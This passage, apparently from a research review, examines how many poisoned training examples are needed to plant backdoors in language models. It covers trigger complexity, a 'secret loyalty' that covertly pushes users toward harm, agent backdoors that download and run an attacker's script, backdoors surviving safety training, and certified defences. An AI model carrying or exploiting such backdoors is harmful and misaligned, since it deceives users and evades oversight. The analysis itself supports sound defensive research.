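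Their main explanation is sample efficiency, meaning that larger models tend to learn more from each example. Alternatively, larger models might lose their safety training more easily. They propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes pick up harmless behaviours, since sample efficiency should help with those too. They trained only a small set of added weights in each model, so the trend may differ when a developer updates every weight.

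The later pretraining results don't show a clear advantage for larger models, but Souly and colleagues see them as consistent with the findings of Bowen and colleagues. The same number of documents was enough to poison the larger models, even though they trained on far more clean data. If clean data weakens the poison even slightly, the models' larger size must offset that effect.

Their own runs show little sign of that weakening, since adding clean data at a fixed model size made no clear difference. If clean data has no effect and larger models learn from fewer examples, the largest model should have needed fewer documents than the smallest. But 250 documents were enough for the smallest and 100 were too few for the largest, so any such advantage is less than a factor of 2.5.

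The fine-tuning evidence is mixed too. *The 'Sure' Trap* found about the same threshold for its smaller and larger Llama models, but some agentic backdoors succeed more often in larger models. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data in pretraining, an experimenter would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, and vary the amount of data for each size, with poison counts between 100 and 250.

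## What makes the required number rise?

The count that Souly and colleagues call "near-constant" applies to one behaviour, one trigger and one training method. A different attack can require many more poisoned examples. If a difficult backdoor took 5,000 examples in both a dataset of a million and a dataset of a billion, its count would also be constant, but 250 documents would not be enough to install it.

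Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples to train an agent to steal credentials. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training.

### Triggers with several parts

A defender who discovers a one-word trigger can block the word, so an attacker may prefer a trigger that needs several words at once, which nobody is likely to type by accident. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested how the amount of data the attacker needs grows with the number of parts in the trigger.

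Kaneko fine-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed hostile reply when a prompt contained all of k chosen strings, for each k from 1 to 10. The training samples held 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples. Kaneko recorded the smallest sample that brought the error on new prompts down to 5%. The error is the average of how often the model failed to give the reply when all k strings were present and how often it gave the reply when they were not.

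The number of examples needed rose with k. Kaneko plots this increase without stating the figures, but the comparisons with a defender, described below, imply that about 3,000 examples were enough for eight strings. The sample sizes go up in roughly threefold steps, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. The samples also include prompts without the full trigger, so their sizes can't be compared directly with counts of poisoned documents.

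Partial triggers probably explain much of the rise. If the trigger has three strings, a model that has wrongly learned to react to any one of them will still respond whenever all three are present. Its mistake shows only on prompts with one or two of them. With ten strings, the model has to distinguish nine from ten, a much smaller relative difference than between none and one.

Kaneko also tested a defence that trains a model to recognise the trigger. Given correct labels, the defender needed the same sample size as the attacker or one step more. A real defender would have to find the labels first, so Kaneko also tried a method that searches the poisoned model for inputs that activate the backdoor. With the labels this method produced, the defender needed about one further step for three to eight strings. At nine strings, the defence failed in some of the five runs even with 10,000 examples,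 and at ten, it failed in most. A more complex trigger therefore requires more examples from the attacker but also makes the backdoor harder to reconstruct.

### Triggers that follow a rule

In another experiment by Kaneko, each prompt was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

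The table shows how accurately the poisoned models told triggers from other lists, as a range over four models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | 10 triggers | 100 triggers | 1,000 triggers | 10,000 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 49–52% | 53–62% | 68–83% | 86–94% |
| Secret weighted sum | 49–51% | 48–51% | 49–52% | 50–51% |

The easy rule can be stated in one sentence, but the models needed thousands of triggers to learn it well. They never learned the hard rule. With 10,000 triggers, they classified 82 to 87% of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised many of them, but this didn't help them classify new lists.

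Kaneko proves that a similar limit applies to any trigger that is hard to learn. Suppose an attacker labels m inputs according to a secret rule, and training on them produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. The training procedure has then learned the rule from m labelled examples. An efficient attacker therefore can't plant a rule this way if no efficient procedure can learn it. The proof assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels, and that the training inputs resemble the ones the attacker will use later. The limit doesn't apply to attacks outside data poisoning that edit the model's weights directly.

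Learning theory also gives a minimum number of examples. The VC dimension d of a family of rules is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For any learner, some rule in the family requires at least on the order of

( d + log(1/δ) ) / ε

examples to reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ. For a small ε and a large d, doubling d roughly doubles this minimum. Kaneko uses the bound for a defender trying to reconstruct the trigger, but it applies to the attacker too, since planting a trigger means getting a model to learn it.

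A trigger that seems complicated to a person can still be easy for a model to learn. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need any particular word. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack worked 91% of the time on average. By contrast, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger of 100 random tokens worked only 8.4% of the time, while a meaningful trigger worked 98.2% of the time. The paper suggests that random text needs more poisoned examples because it lacks the patterns of ordinary language.

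Triggers based on grammar or style can remain imprecise even with a large budget. Kaneko tested three such attacks with 10,000 triggers each. A grammatical pattern set off the backdoor 84% of the time, but the backdoor also fired on 12% of prompts without the pattern. The figures were 76% and 18% for a writing style, and 89% and 9% for a statistical pattern of word choice.

### Does a subtler behaviour need more examples?

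In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to have a "secret loyalty", which means covertly advancing one person's interests. The models encouraged users to take harmful action when they expressed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician. The models refused when the users' views favoured another politician or were not extreme.

For comparison, they trained a simple backdoor that makes the model answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence. This backdoor appeared between 640 and 832 training samples, whereas the loyalty attack used a training file of about 60,000. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, but the two attacks also differ in several other ways.

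| | Simple backdoor | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One exact phrase | Extreme views that favour one politician |
| Behaviour | One fixed sentence | Encouraging harmful acts, in varied words |
| Figure reported | 640 to 832 samples seen during training | 60,237 conversations in the training file |
| Success rate | 100% by 896 samples | About 70% |
| How they measured success | Whether the model gave the sentence | Another language model's judgement |

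The 60,237 is the size of the whole file, including the conversations in which the model refuses. It isn't a measured minimum, and a much smaller file might have worked nearly as well. The figure for the simple backdoor counts samples seen rather than file size. Counted that way, the larger file comes to roughly 81,000 samples, because the model went through it about 1.35 times.

Even with matching counts, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the behaviour, because the loyalty has a much harder trigger. The loyalty also has to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests, whereas a sentence of praise doesn't. A fairer test would pair the exact-phrase trigger with the harmful encouragement, and the extreme-views trigger with the fixed sentence, and record when each backdoor appeared.

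The experiment gives clearer evidence about how precisely the backdoor fires. The simple backdoor worked every time by 896 samples, but at around 1,024 it also fired on 21% of prompts without the trigger. That rate fell to 1% by 16,000 samples. An attacker who needs to stay hidden may therefore need many more examples than one who only needs the backdoor to work, though the extra examples may not need to contain the trigger.

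The refusals in the loyalty's training file served the same purpose. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained without them showed the behaviour in 77% of the conversations meant to trigger it, compared with 69.5% for the main model. But it also misbehaved in 22% of conversations without extreme views of the right kind and in 19% of those about other politicians, compared with 1.5% and 0% for the main model.

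Lamerton and Roger also mixed the poison with different amounts of ordinary conversation, while keeping the model's exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000. As the poison share fell from 12.5% to 6.25% and then 3.125%, the loyalty's success rate went from 61.5% to 64.5% and then 55.5%, differences small enough to be due to chance. So the number of exposures required may also be nearly constant for a subtle behaviour, at least over this fourfold range of poison shares. But if 48,000 exposures is far more than the model needs, the test would miss a moderate rise in the required number.

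An elaborate behaviour doesn't always take thousands of poisoned examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, 200 poisoned examples, or 5% of the fine-tuning data, planted a hidden malicious action in agents built on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, with less than a third of the poison that the credential-stealing agent needed.

A few hundred examples can produce a behaviour that none of them shows. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model to answer with outdated bird names whenever the prompt included the name Michael. With 600 such examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model answered general questions like someone from the 19th century 77% of the time when the prompt included "Michael". With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it did so only 7.7% of the time. The threshold for this behaviour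 therefore seems to lie between 100 and 600, provided the clean examples are similar to the poisoned ones.

### Surviving the training of an agent

An attacker who poisons web text needs a backdoor that lasts through post-training. Hu and colleagues tested this by training agents from scratch. They pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents.

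They then used clean data to turn each model, in three stages, into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The first stage was fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of commands, ordinary answers and safe responses. The second used Direct Preference Optimization on 9,369 safety comparisons. In the third, the agent practised on 200 command-line tasks and received a reward for solving them.

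The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which might reach the agent inside a message or log file. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user might include in a request without the attacker's help.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. "Demonstrations" imitate conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and writes the command. "Declarations" state the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose. The table gives the results after all three stages of clean training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

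| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Declarations: at least one success in 32 attempts | Declarations: success per attempt | Demonstrations: at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | File path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| 600 million | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
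| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues' headline success rate of about 92% is the share of prompts for which the agent writes the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker with many potential victims, but most other studies report the success rate of a single attempt, which here is 51% at best.

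If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

In the best run with the rare string, p averaged 4%, which would give 73% if p were the same for every prompt. The actual figure was 20%, so all the successes came from a fifth of the prompts, where the agent wrote the command in about one attempt in five.

The poison was hard to notice in other ways. On prompts without a trigger, the finished agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

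### Size, trigger and document design

Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of clean data and poison, so their results show the effect of model size more directly than the compute-optimal pretraining runs. Larger models were more vulnerable on average. The trend is clear for the file path, but the ranges for the rare string overlap, so three runs per size are too few to be confident of a trend. The smallest model had 167 training tokens per parameter and the largest had 25, which may have affected how well they retained the poison.

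Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. Lamerton and Roger found no such advantage for their secret loyalty, which succeeded about 70% of the time in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. But they planted it during fine-tuning, with so much data that even the smallest model may have learned as much as it could.

The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret. The file path may have done better partly because its prompts suited the attack. They ask the agent to set something up, sometimes by running a remote script, so downloading a script is close to what the user wants. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded download and installation tasks from the rare-string prompts. The trigger-free controls also don't include the same setup requests with a different company's path, so they don't show how much the backdoor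 depends on the company name.

After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter agents wrote the command for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents, so they had not just memorised particular paths.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations at the same budget. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that the agent can apply in a new format. The declarations also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety may explain some of the difference.

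### How much did the clean training remove?

Preference training and practice on tasks, the two stages after fine-tuning, did little to remove the backdoor from the 4-billion-parameter model. For the file path, the share of prompts with at least one success was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after practice on tasks. For the rare string, the shares were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

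The effect of the first stage is unknown. Before fine-tuning, a model can't follow the conversation format used in the test, so the backdoor hardly shows even if the model has learned it. When a small amount of poison fails in this test, the model may never have learned the backdoor, or the clean fine-tuning may have erased it.

*Malice in Agentland* also found that a backdoor survived reward-based training, with the attack success rate still at 99.7% after one pass. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed its task. A poisoned agent can complete the task and also carry out the attacker's action, so the training did not discourage the attack. Also penalising unexpected actions might give a different result.

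Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive inconclusive. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors persist better in large models, but those backdoors did not come from pretraining.

### What happened with less poison?

Hu and colleagues reduced the poison budget for the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.1% to 0.0005%, using declarations and the rare string. They also trained the smaller models on less data, following the compute-optimal rule. Each row below is one run, which again counts as a success if at least one in 32 attempts works.

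| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 600 million | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 600 million | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
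| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the file path, 250 documents produced no successes at any of the three sizes. These documents were much shorter than the 250 that produced gibberish, but even 2,500 of them, which together contain slightly more text than the 250 gibberish documents, produced a success rate of at most 1.4%.

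For the largest model, cutting the poison by a factor of 200 reduced success from 20.0% to 1.4%. The true fall may be smaller, because the 20.0% came from the best of three runs at 0.1% poison, and the worst reached only 3.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is about six prompts out of 1,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

The dataset stayed at 100 billion tokens in these runs, so they can't show whether the share or the count caused the fall. The other runs don't show this either, because model size and dataset size change together.

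Three runs used the same 50,000 poisoned documents, and their success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The number of poisoned documents can't explain the differences, and neither can their share of the training data, which was highest in the run with 0.6%. The attack succeeded 20.8% of the time on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with at most 9.4% in that model's three main runs, which used 500,000 poisoned documents. The model trained on a smaller amount of clean data in the 50,000-document run, which may have helped the attacker, but chance could also produce differences of this size. To separate the effect of share from that of count, an experimenter could train the 4-billion-parameter model on 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens with the same 50,000 poisoned documents, and repeat each run several times.

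### Which factors multiply the count?

Few of these experiments measured how many examples an attacker needs. Kaneko measured how that number changes with the number of strings in a trigger, but only in coarse steps. In the earlier German backdoor test, a lower learning rate raised the required number several-fold. Hu and colleagues varied model size and document design, but measured success at a fixed budget. Their results show that both factors can greatly affect success, but not how many demonstrations would be as effective as 500,000 declarations, or whether any number would be.

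How the factors combine is also unknown. If a complex trigger and a complex behaviour each need ten times as many examples, an attacker who wants both might need a hundred times as many. The total could be smaller if the model can learn both from the same examples.

For complex triggers and behaviours, the required number might be higher but still stay flat as the dataset grows, or it might rise with the dataset. Even the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted produces only one fixed command. They did not test commands that adapt to the user's machine, or a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits.

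## When does the share of poisoned data still decide the outcome?

The share of poisoned data still matters when an attacker wants to lower a model's general accuracy, because the poison has to outweigh the many correct answers to ordinary inputs in the clean data. Clean data rarely contain examples that contradict a backdoor.

### A limit that more data cannot raise

Kearns and Li proved a limit for malicious noise, in which the attacker controls a randomly chosen share η of the training examples. No learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

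η < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error target of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or just under 4.8%.

The attacker reaches this limit by making two different rules produce the same data. Suppose one email in 20 is the same standard notice about an unpaid invoice. Under rule A the notice is spam, under rule B it is legitimate, and the rules agree on all other mail. A training set of 105,000 emails contains 100,000 honest ones, including about 5,000 copies of the notice with the true label. The attacker controls the remaining 5,000 emails and makes them all copies of the notice with the opposite label. Whichever rule is true, the learner receives about 5,000 notices labelled "spam" and about 5,000 labelled "legitimate", so it can do no better than guess. A wrong guess misclassifies 5% of all mail.

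The attacker's 5,000 emails are 4.8% of the training set. With ten times as much mail, there would be ten times as many honest notices, so the attacker would need 50,000 emails. With 5,000, they could hide the truth only about a notice that made up 0.5% of the mail.

An attacker who can relabel honest notices needs only about half as many poisoned notices as one who inserts new ones, because relabelling 2,500 of the 5,000 also leaves equal numbers with each label.

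This is a worst case because it assumes that the learner has no other reason to prefer one rule, such as the wording of similar emails. A learner that could always find the rule with the fewest mistakes would lose little more than the limit requires. Suppose the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes on 100,000 honest examples, and the attacker inserts 500 more examples. That rule makes at most 1,500 mistakes on the combined set, so the rule with the fewest mistakes there makes at most 1,500 on the honest examples. The error on honest examples therefore rises from 1% to at most 1.5%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* uses the same argument.

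### How much damage can a given share do?

Developers usually train models to minimise a loss rather than the number of mistakes, and one extreme example can add far more to the loss than an ordinary one. Without filtering, a single poisoned example can sometimes change a model by an arbitrary amount.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded the damage for a developer who first removes outliers and then trains on what remains. If the attacker inserts r poisoned examples for each clean one, the test loss is at most about

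average clean loss + r · (highest loss of any example that passes the filter)

Both losses are for the same model, and the bound holds for whichever model makes the total smallest. If the average clean loss is 0.10 and the worst example that passes the filter has a loss of 2, then 3% poison gives a bound of 0.16. If the attacker inserts the same number of examples into ten times as much clean data, the poison's contribution falls from 0.06 to 0.006, and the bound falls to 0.106.

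The algorithm repeatedly finds the example with the highest loss that still passes the filter, adds it to the attack and adjusts the model to fit it. This produces both an upper bound on the damage and an actual attack, so a developer can see how close the attack comes to the bound. The method assumes a convex loss (one where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best), which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also assumes the training set is large enough to represent the test data and the filter doesn't remove important clean examples.

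Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear classifiers with a filter that removed examples far from the true centre of their class. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the proved upper bounds were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has many features that are only weakly related to whether a review is positive, so the attacker has more ways to build a harmful example that passes the filter.

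A real developer doesn't know the true class centres and has to estimate them from the poisoned data. Estimating them made little difference on the image tasks with at most 5% poison, but with 30% the attacker could shift the estimates and raise the error on the digits to 40%. The damage from a given share of poison can therefore vary greatly with the data and the filter.

### Clean performance in language models

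In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning worsens a language model's performance on ordinary text. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by either random text or a French translation of an English document. They added these documents until they made up a chosen share of the tokens, then compared each model with a clean one of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens.

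They evaluated both models on clean text only. If P stands for perplexity and s for the poison share, the relative damage approximately followed a power law:

P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C · sᵃ

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the attacker's share falls. If the share drops to a tenth of its original value, the damage drops to a hundredth of its original value when a is 2, to a tenth when a is 1, and only to about a third when a is 0.5. In the experiments, the exponent was not a whole number.

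This is surprising because smooth models normally give an exponent of 2. Take a model with one parameter θ. Clean data have the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and poisoned data have the loss (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − s) · θ²/2 + s · (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = s, so the poison moves the parameter by an amount proportional to its share. The clean loss there is s²/2. A smooth loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small shift in the parameter raises the loss very little, and a shift twice as large raises it four times as much. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth enough and the clean model is at such a minimum.

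To get a fractional exponent, they combine two ingredients. The first is heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry much of what the model can learn. The second is a cutoff τ on how much any one example can count. A low cutoff throws away information from the rare clean examples, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high cutoff gives the poison more influence, in proportion to s·τ^γ. Here β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the attack. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to s^(−1/(β+γ)). The parameters are then off by about s^(β/(β+γ)), and squaring this as before gives

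a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β and γ are equal, a is 1. As the tails get thinner, β grows and a returns to 2.

They also solved a simple regression model exactly and found that the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each feature. In one case, the damage is proportional to the poisoned share s when every feature has plenty of clean examples, but to √s when each has only a few. Plentiful clean data dilutes the poison on every feature, but when clean data is scarce, a single poisoned example can outweigh the clean examples for the feature it affects, and s determines how many features this happens to.

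The link between these models and language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts like a cutoff, because the model has not yet learned the patterns that take longest. They measured a spectrum consistent with heavy tails in one 168-million-parameter model. But their derivation assumes that training stops near the point where the two errors balance, and a developer has no reason to stop there.

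The experiments also don't separate the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents. At a given model size and point in training, every model had seen about the same number of tokens, so doubling the share also doubled the number of poisoned documents. Both C and a changed during training and between model sizes, so a given share doesn't always cause the same damage. Comparing model sizes is also complicated because the largest model was trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice as many as the paper's formula gives.

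Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poisoned data than most backdoor studies do, and they warn that the power law may not extend to very small shares. They did not measure whether their triggers worked. Souly and colleagues used a similar kind of poison to plant a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, so the same set of documents can probably both plant a backdoor, which depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, and lower the model's general quality, which depends on how much clean data is mixed in with them.

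### A defence whose guarantee grows with the data

The share of poisoned data also matters for some provable defences. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence that limits how much each training example can influence the model. It works in four steps.

1. The developer splits the training set into parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Adding or removing one example therefore never moves another.
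2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, with a fixed order and random seed, so that the model depends only on what the part contains.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.
4. The developer calculates the certified budget, the amount of poisoning that the defence provably withstands for that prediction.

Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. This can narrow the gap by two, as a flipped label can in the earlier vote among neighbours. The certified budget is therefore half the gap, rounded down.

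Suppose the developer splits 50,000 examples into 1,000 parts of 50, and the models vote 700 to 300. The gap is 400, so the prediction withstands 200 insertions, or 199 if the runner-up has the lower class number, because ties go to the lower number. If the developer instead splits 500,000 examples into 10,000 parts of 50 and the vote is 7,000 to 3,000, the prediction withstands about 2,000 insertions, which is ten times as many but still 0.4% of the original data.

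Modifying an example uses twice as much of the attacker's budget as inserting one. The old version disappears from one part of the training data and the new version may land in another, so a single modification can change two votes. A budget of 200 insertions therefore covers only 100 modifications.

The parts have to be large enough to train a useful model, and 50 examples are far too few for a hard task. The table gives the budgets that at least half of the test images withstood. The last column comes from a variant for label flipping, in which every model trains on all the images but only the labels in its own part. Images are also assigned to parts without using their labels, so flipping a label can change only one vote.

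| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Label flips |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The nine poisoned images covered by the guarantee are 0.018% of CIFAR-10. Ten would not necessarily succeed, because the guarantee assumes that every model trained on a poisoned part of the data changes its vote to the attacker's class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the guarantees by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed plan.

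### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Could a better defence withstand far more? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose an upper limit. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify a particular input reliably. They conjecture that no defence trained on n examples can withstand more than about

n / m

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the task needs 50 examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 1,000. If the task needs 5,000, it is on the order of 10. For a given task, the limit grows in proportion to the dataset.

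If one example in m is poisoned, a random sample of m examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs m examples can't count on getting a clean set. The same relation holds for the invoice notices. A learner must see about 20 emails to expect one notice, and the attacker had to control about one email in 21 to hide the notice's label.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, the learner can already sort pictures perfectly into k piles and only has to learn each pile's name. It needs on the order of k labelled pictures to see one from the right pile. The attacker can hide a pile's name by altering about one picture in k. The proof assumes that the learner knows nothing about the names in advance, and that the attacker knows how the clean data are distributed and can both insert and remove examples.

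If the conjecture holds and the models in Deep Partition Aggregation learn as efficiently as possible, the defence is within a constant factor of the best possible one. In the example with 1,000 parts of 50, the prediction withstood 200 insertions, which is a fifth of n/m if m is 50. The way to improve the defence is then to use models that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this with better data augmentation, which doubled the certified budgets on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on the traffic signs without lowering accuracy.

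The conjecture applies to one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this can exaggerate how much an attacker can reduce overall accuracy, because the poison that changes one prediction may not affect another.

### Attacks that need only a square root

An earlier result seems to contradict guarantees that grow with the dataset. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that an attacker can defeat any deterministic learner by replacing on the order of √n of the n training examples, even using only correctly labeled replacements.

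The proof relies on random training sets differing less than one might expect. Suppose half of all pictures are outdoor ones, and a model misclassifies a certain photograph only when its training set is among the 1% with the most outdoor pictures. A random set of 10,000 contains about 5,000 outdoor pictures, and only one set in a hundred contains more than about 5,116. An attacker who receives a typical set can therefore cause the error by replacing about 116 indoor pictures with outdoor ones. In sets of a million, the top 1% starts about 1,163 above the average, so the attacker needs only ten times as many replacements for a dataset a hundred times as large.

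In general, suppose the learner gets a given input wrong with probability f when trained on a random clean dataset of n examples. An attacker can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

√( n · ln( 1 / (f·γ) ) )

examples. If f and γ are both 1%, this comes to about 680 replacements for 50,000 examples and 6,800 for 5 million. The share falls from 1.4% to 0.14%.

The attacker needs to know the test input and see the whole training set before choosing what to replace. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker had to decide on each example before seeing the next. That attacker was much weaker, and tampering with a share p of the data raised the error only in proportion to p. The proof also shows only that suitable replacements exist, not that the attacker can find them quickly. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) looks for polynomial-time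 versions of such attacks.

Deep Partition Aggregation is deterministic, so the theorem applies to it too. The two results are compatible because f can change as the dataset grows. Suppose each of 1,000 models has an independent 70% chance of classifying an input correctly. The chance that most of them are wrong is below e^(−80), and the formula gives more than 2,000 replacements, well above the 100 that the vote is certain to withstand. With 10,000 models, the chance is below e^(−800) and the formula gives more than 20,000. The logarithm has grown in proportion to the data, so the attacker's budget has too.

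The square-root attack therefore mainly threatens inputs that the learner sometimes gets wrong even without poison. More data may not protect an ambiguous photograph on which the models split almost evenly. If a clean model almost never gets an input wrong, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a few poisoned examples are enough for the attack.

### Learning when the poison share shrinks

Gao and colleagues studied learning against an attacker who knows the test input. They found that if the share of poisoned data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, any class of rules learnable from clean data remains learnable. But if the share stays constant, however small, some simple classes become unlearnable.

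In one proof, Gao and colleagues defend against poisoning by training on a small random sample. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned, a sample of 100 has at most a 1% chance of containing any of them. If the dataset grows to 100 million examples and the attacker still has only 100 poisoned ones, the developer can train on 1,000 examples and the chance of including a poisoned one is at most 0.1%. This works only if the attacker doesn't know which examples the developer will draw. For an attacker who does know the learner's random choices, Gao and colleagues use a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, based on Levine and Feizi's method, and they can also certify the predictions.

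Both results assume that some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly. They also guarantee only that most test inputs are safe, so they do not rule out the square-root attacks on the rest.

The negative result uses points on two circles in three-dimensional space. Points on the upper circle are positive and those on the lower circle are negative, so a plane through the centre separates them. To change the prediction for one upper point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A plane through the centre, tilted steeply enough to cut off just those two arcs, now fits every label. The altered data look exactly like honest data labelled by the tilted plane, so a learner that can reach any desired accuracy with enough data must eventually learn that plane. With a budget of 1%, the attacker has to flip only about 0.7% of the labels.

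The argument is the same as for the invoice notices, except that the attacker can choose a different false rule for each test input. Under malicious noise, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error rate of about 1%, whereas here the same share lets them cause an error on nearly any single input they choose, though not on all of them at once.

This is consistent with the example in which Deep Partition Aggregation withstood a constant 0.4%, because the parts in that example always held 50 examples, so the models never became more precise as the dataset grew. They would miss a genuine pattern that affected only 0.3% of inputs, and for the same reason an attacker couldn't easily teach them a false one. To keep improving accuracy with more data, the developer has to enlarge the parts, which lowers the share of poisoned data that the defence withstands.

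### Why these results don't rule out near-constant counts

The results differ in which learners they cover. The table shows how the number of poisoned examples changes when the dataset grows a hundredfold.

| Result | What it covers | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li's limit | General accuracy, any learner | 100 times |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, parts of fixed size | One prediction, this defence | 100 times |
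| Lethal Dose Conjecture | One prediction, the best possible defence | 100 times |
| Square-root attack, same clean failure rate | One prediction, any deterministic learner | 10 times |
| Backdoor experiments on language models | A planted behaviour, ordinary training | Little or none |

Kearns and Li's limit and the Lethal Dose Conjecture describe how much poison makes even the best learner fail. A particular learner can fail with much less. 250 documents could therefore be enough to poison an ordinary language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, even if a theorem shows that a better defence could withstand far more. The guarantee for Deep Partition Aggregation applies only to developers who use it.

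In ordinary training, one model learns from every document, so all 250 poisoned ones affect the same parameters and reinforce one another. Deep Partition Aggregation prevents this by confining each document to one of many models, which then vote on the output. The 250 inserted documents can therefore change at most 250 votes, however harmful they are. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

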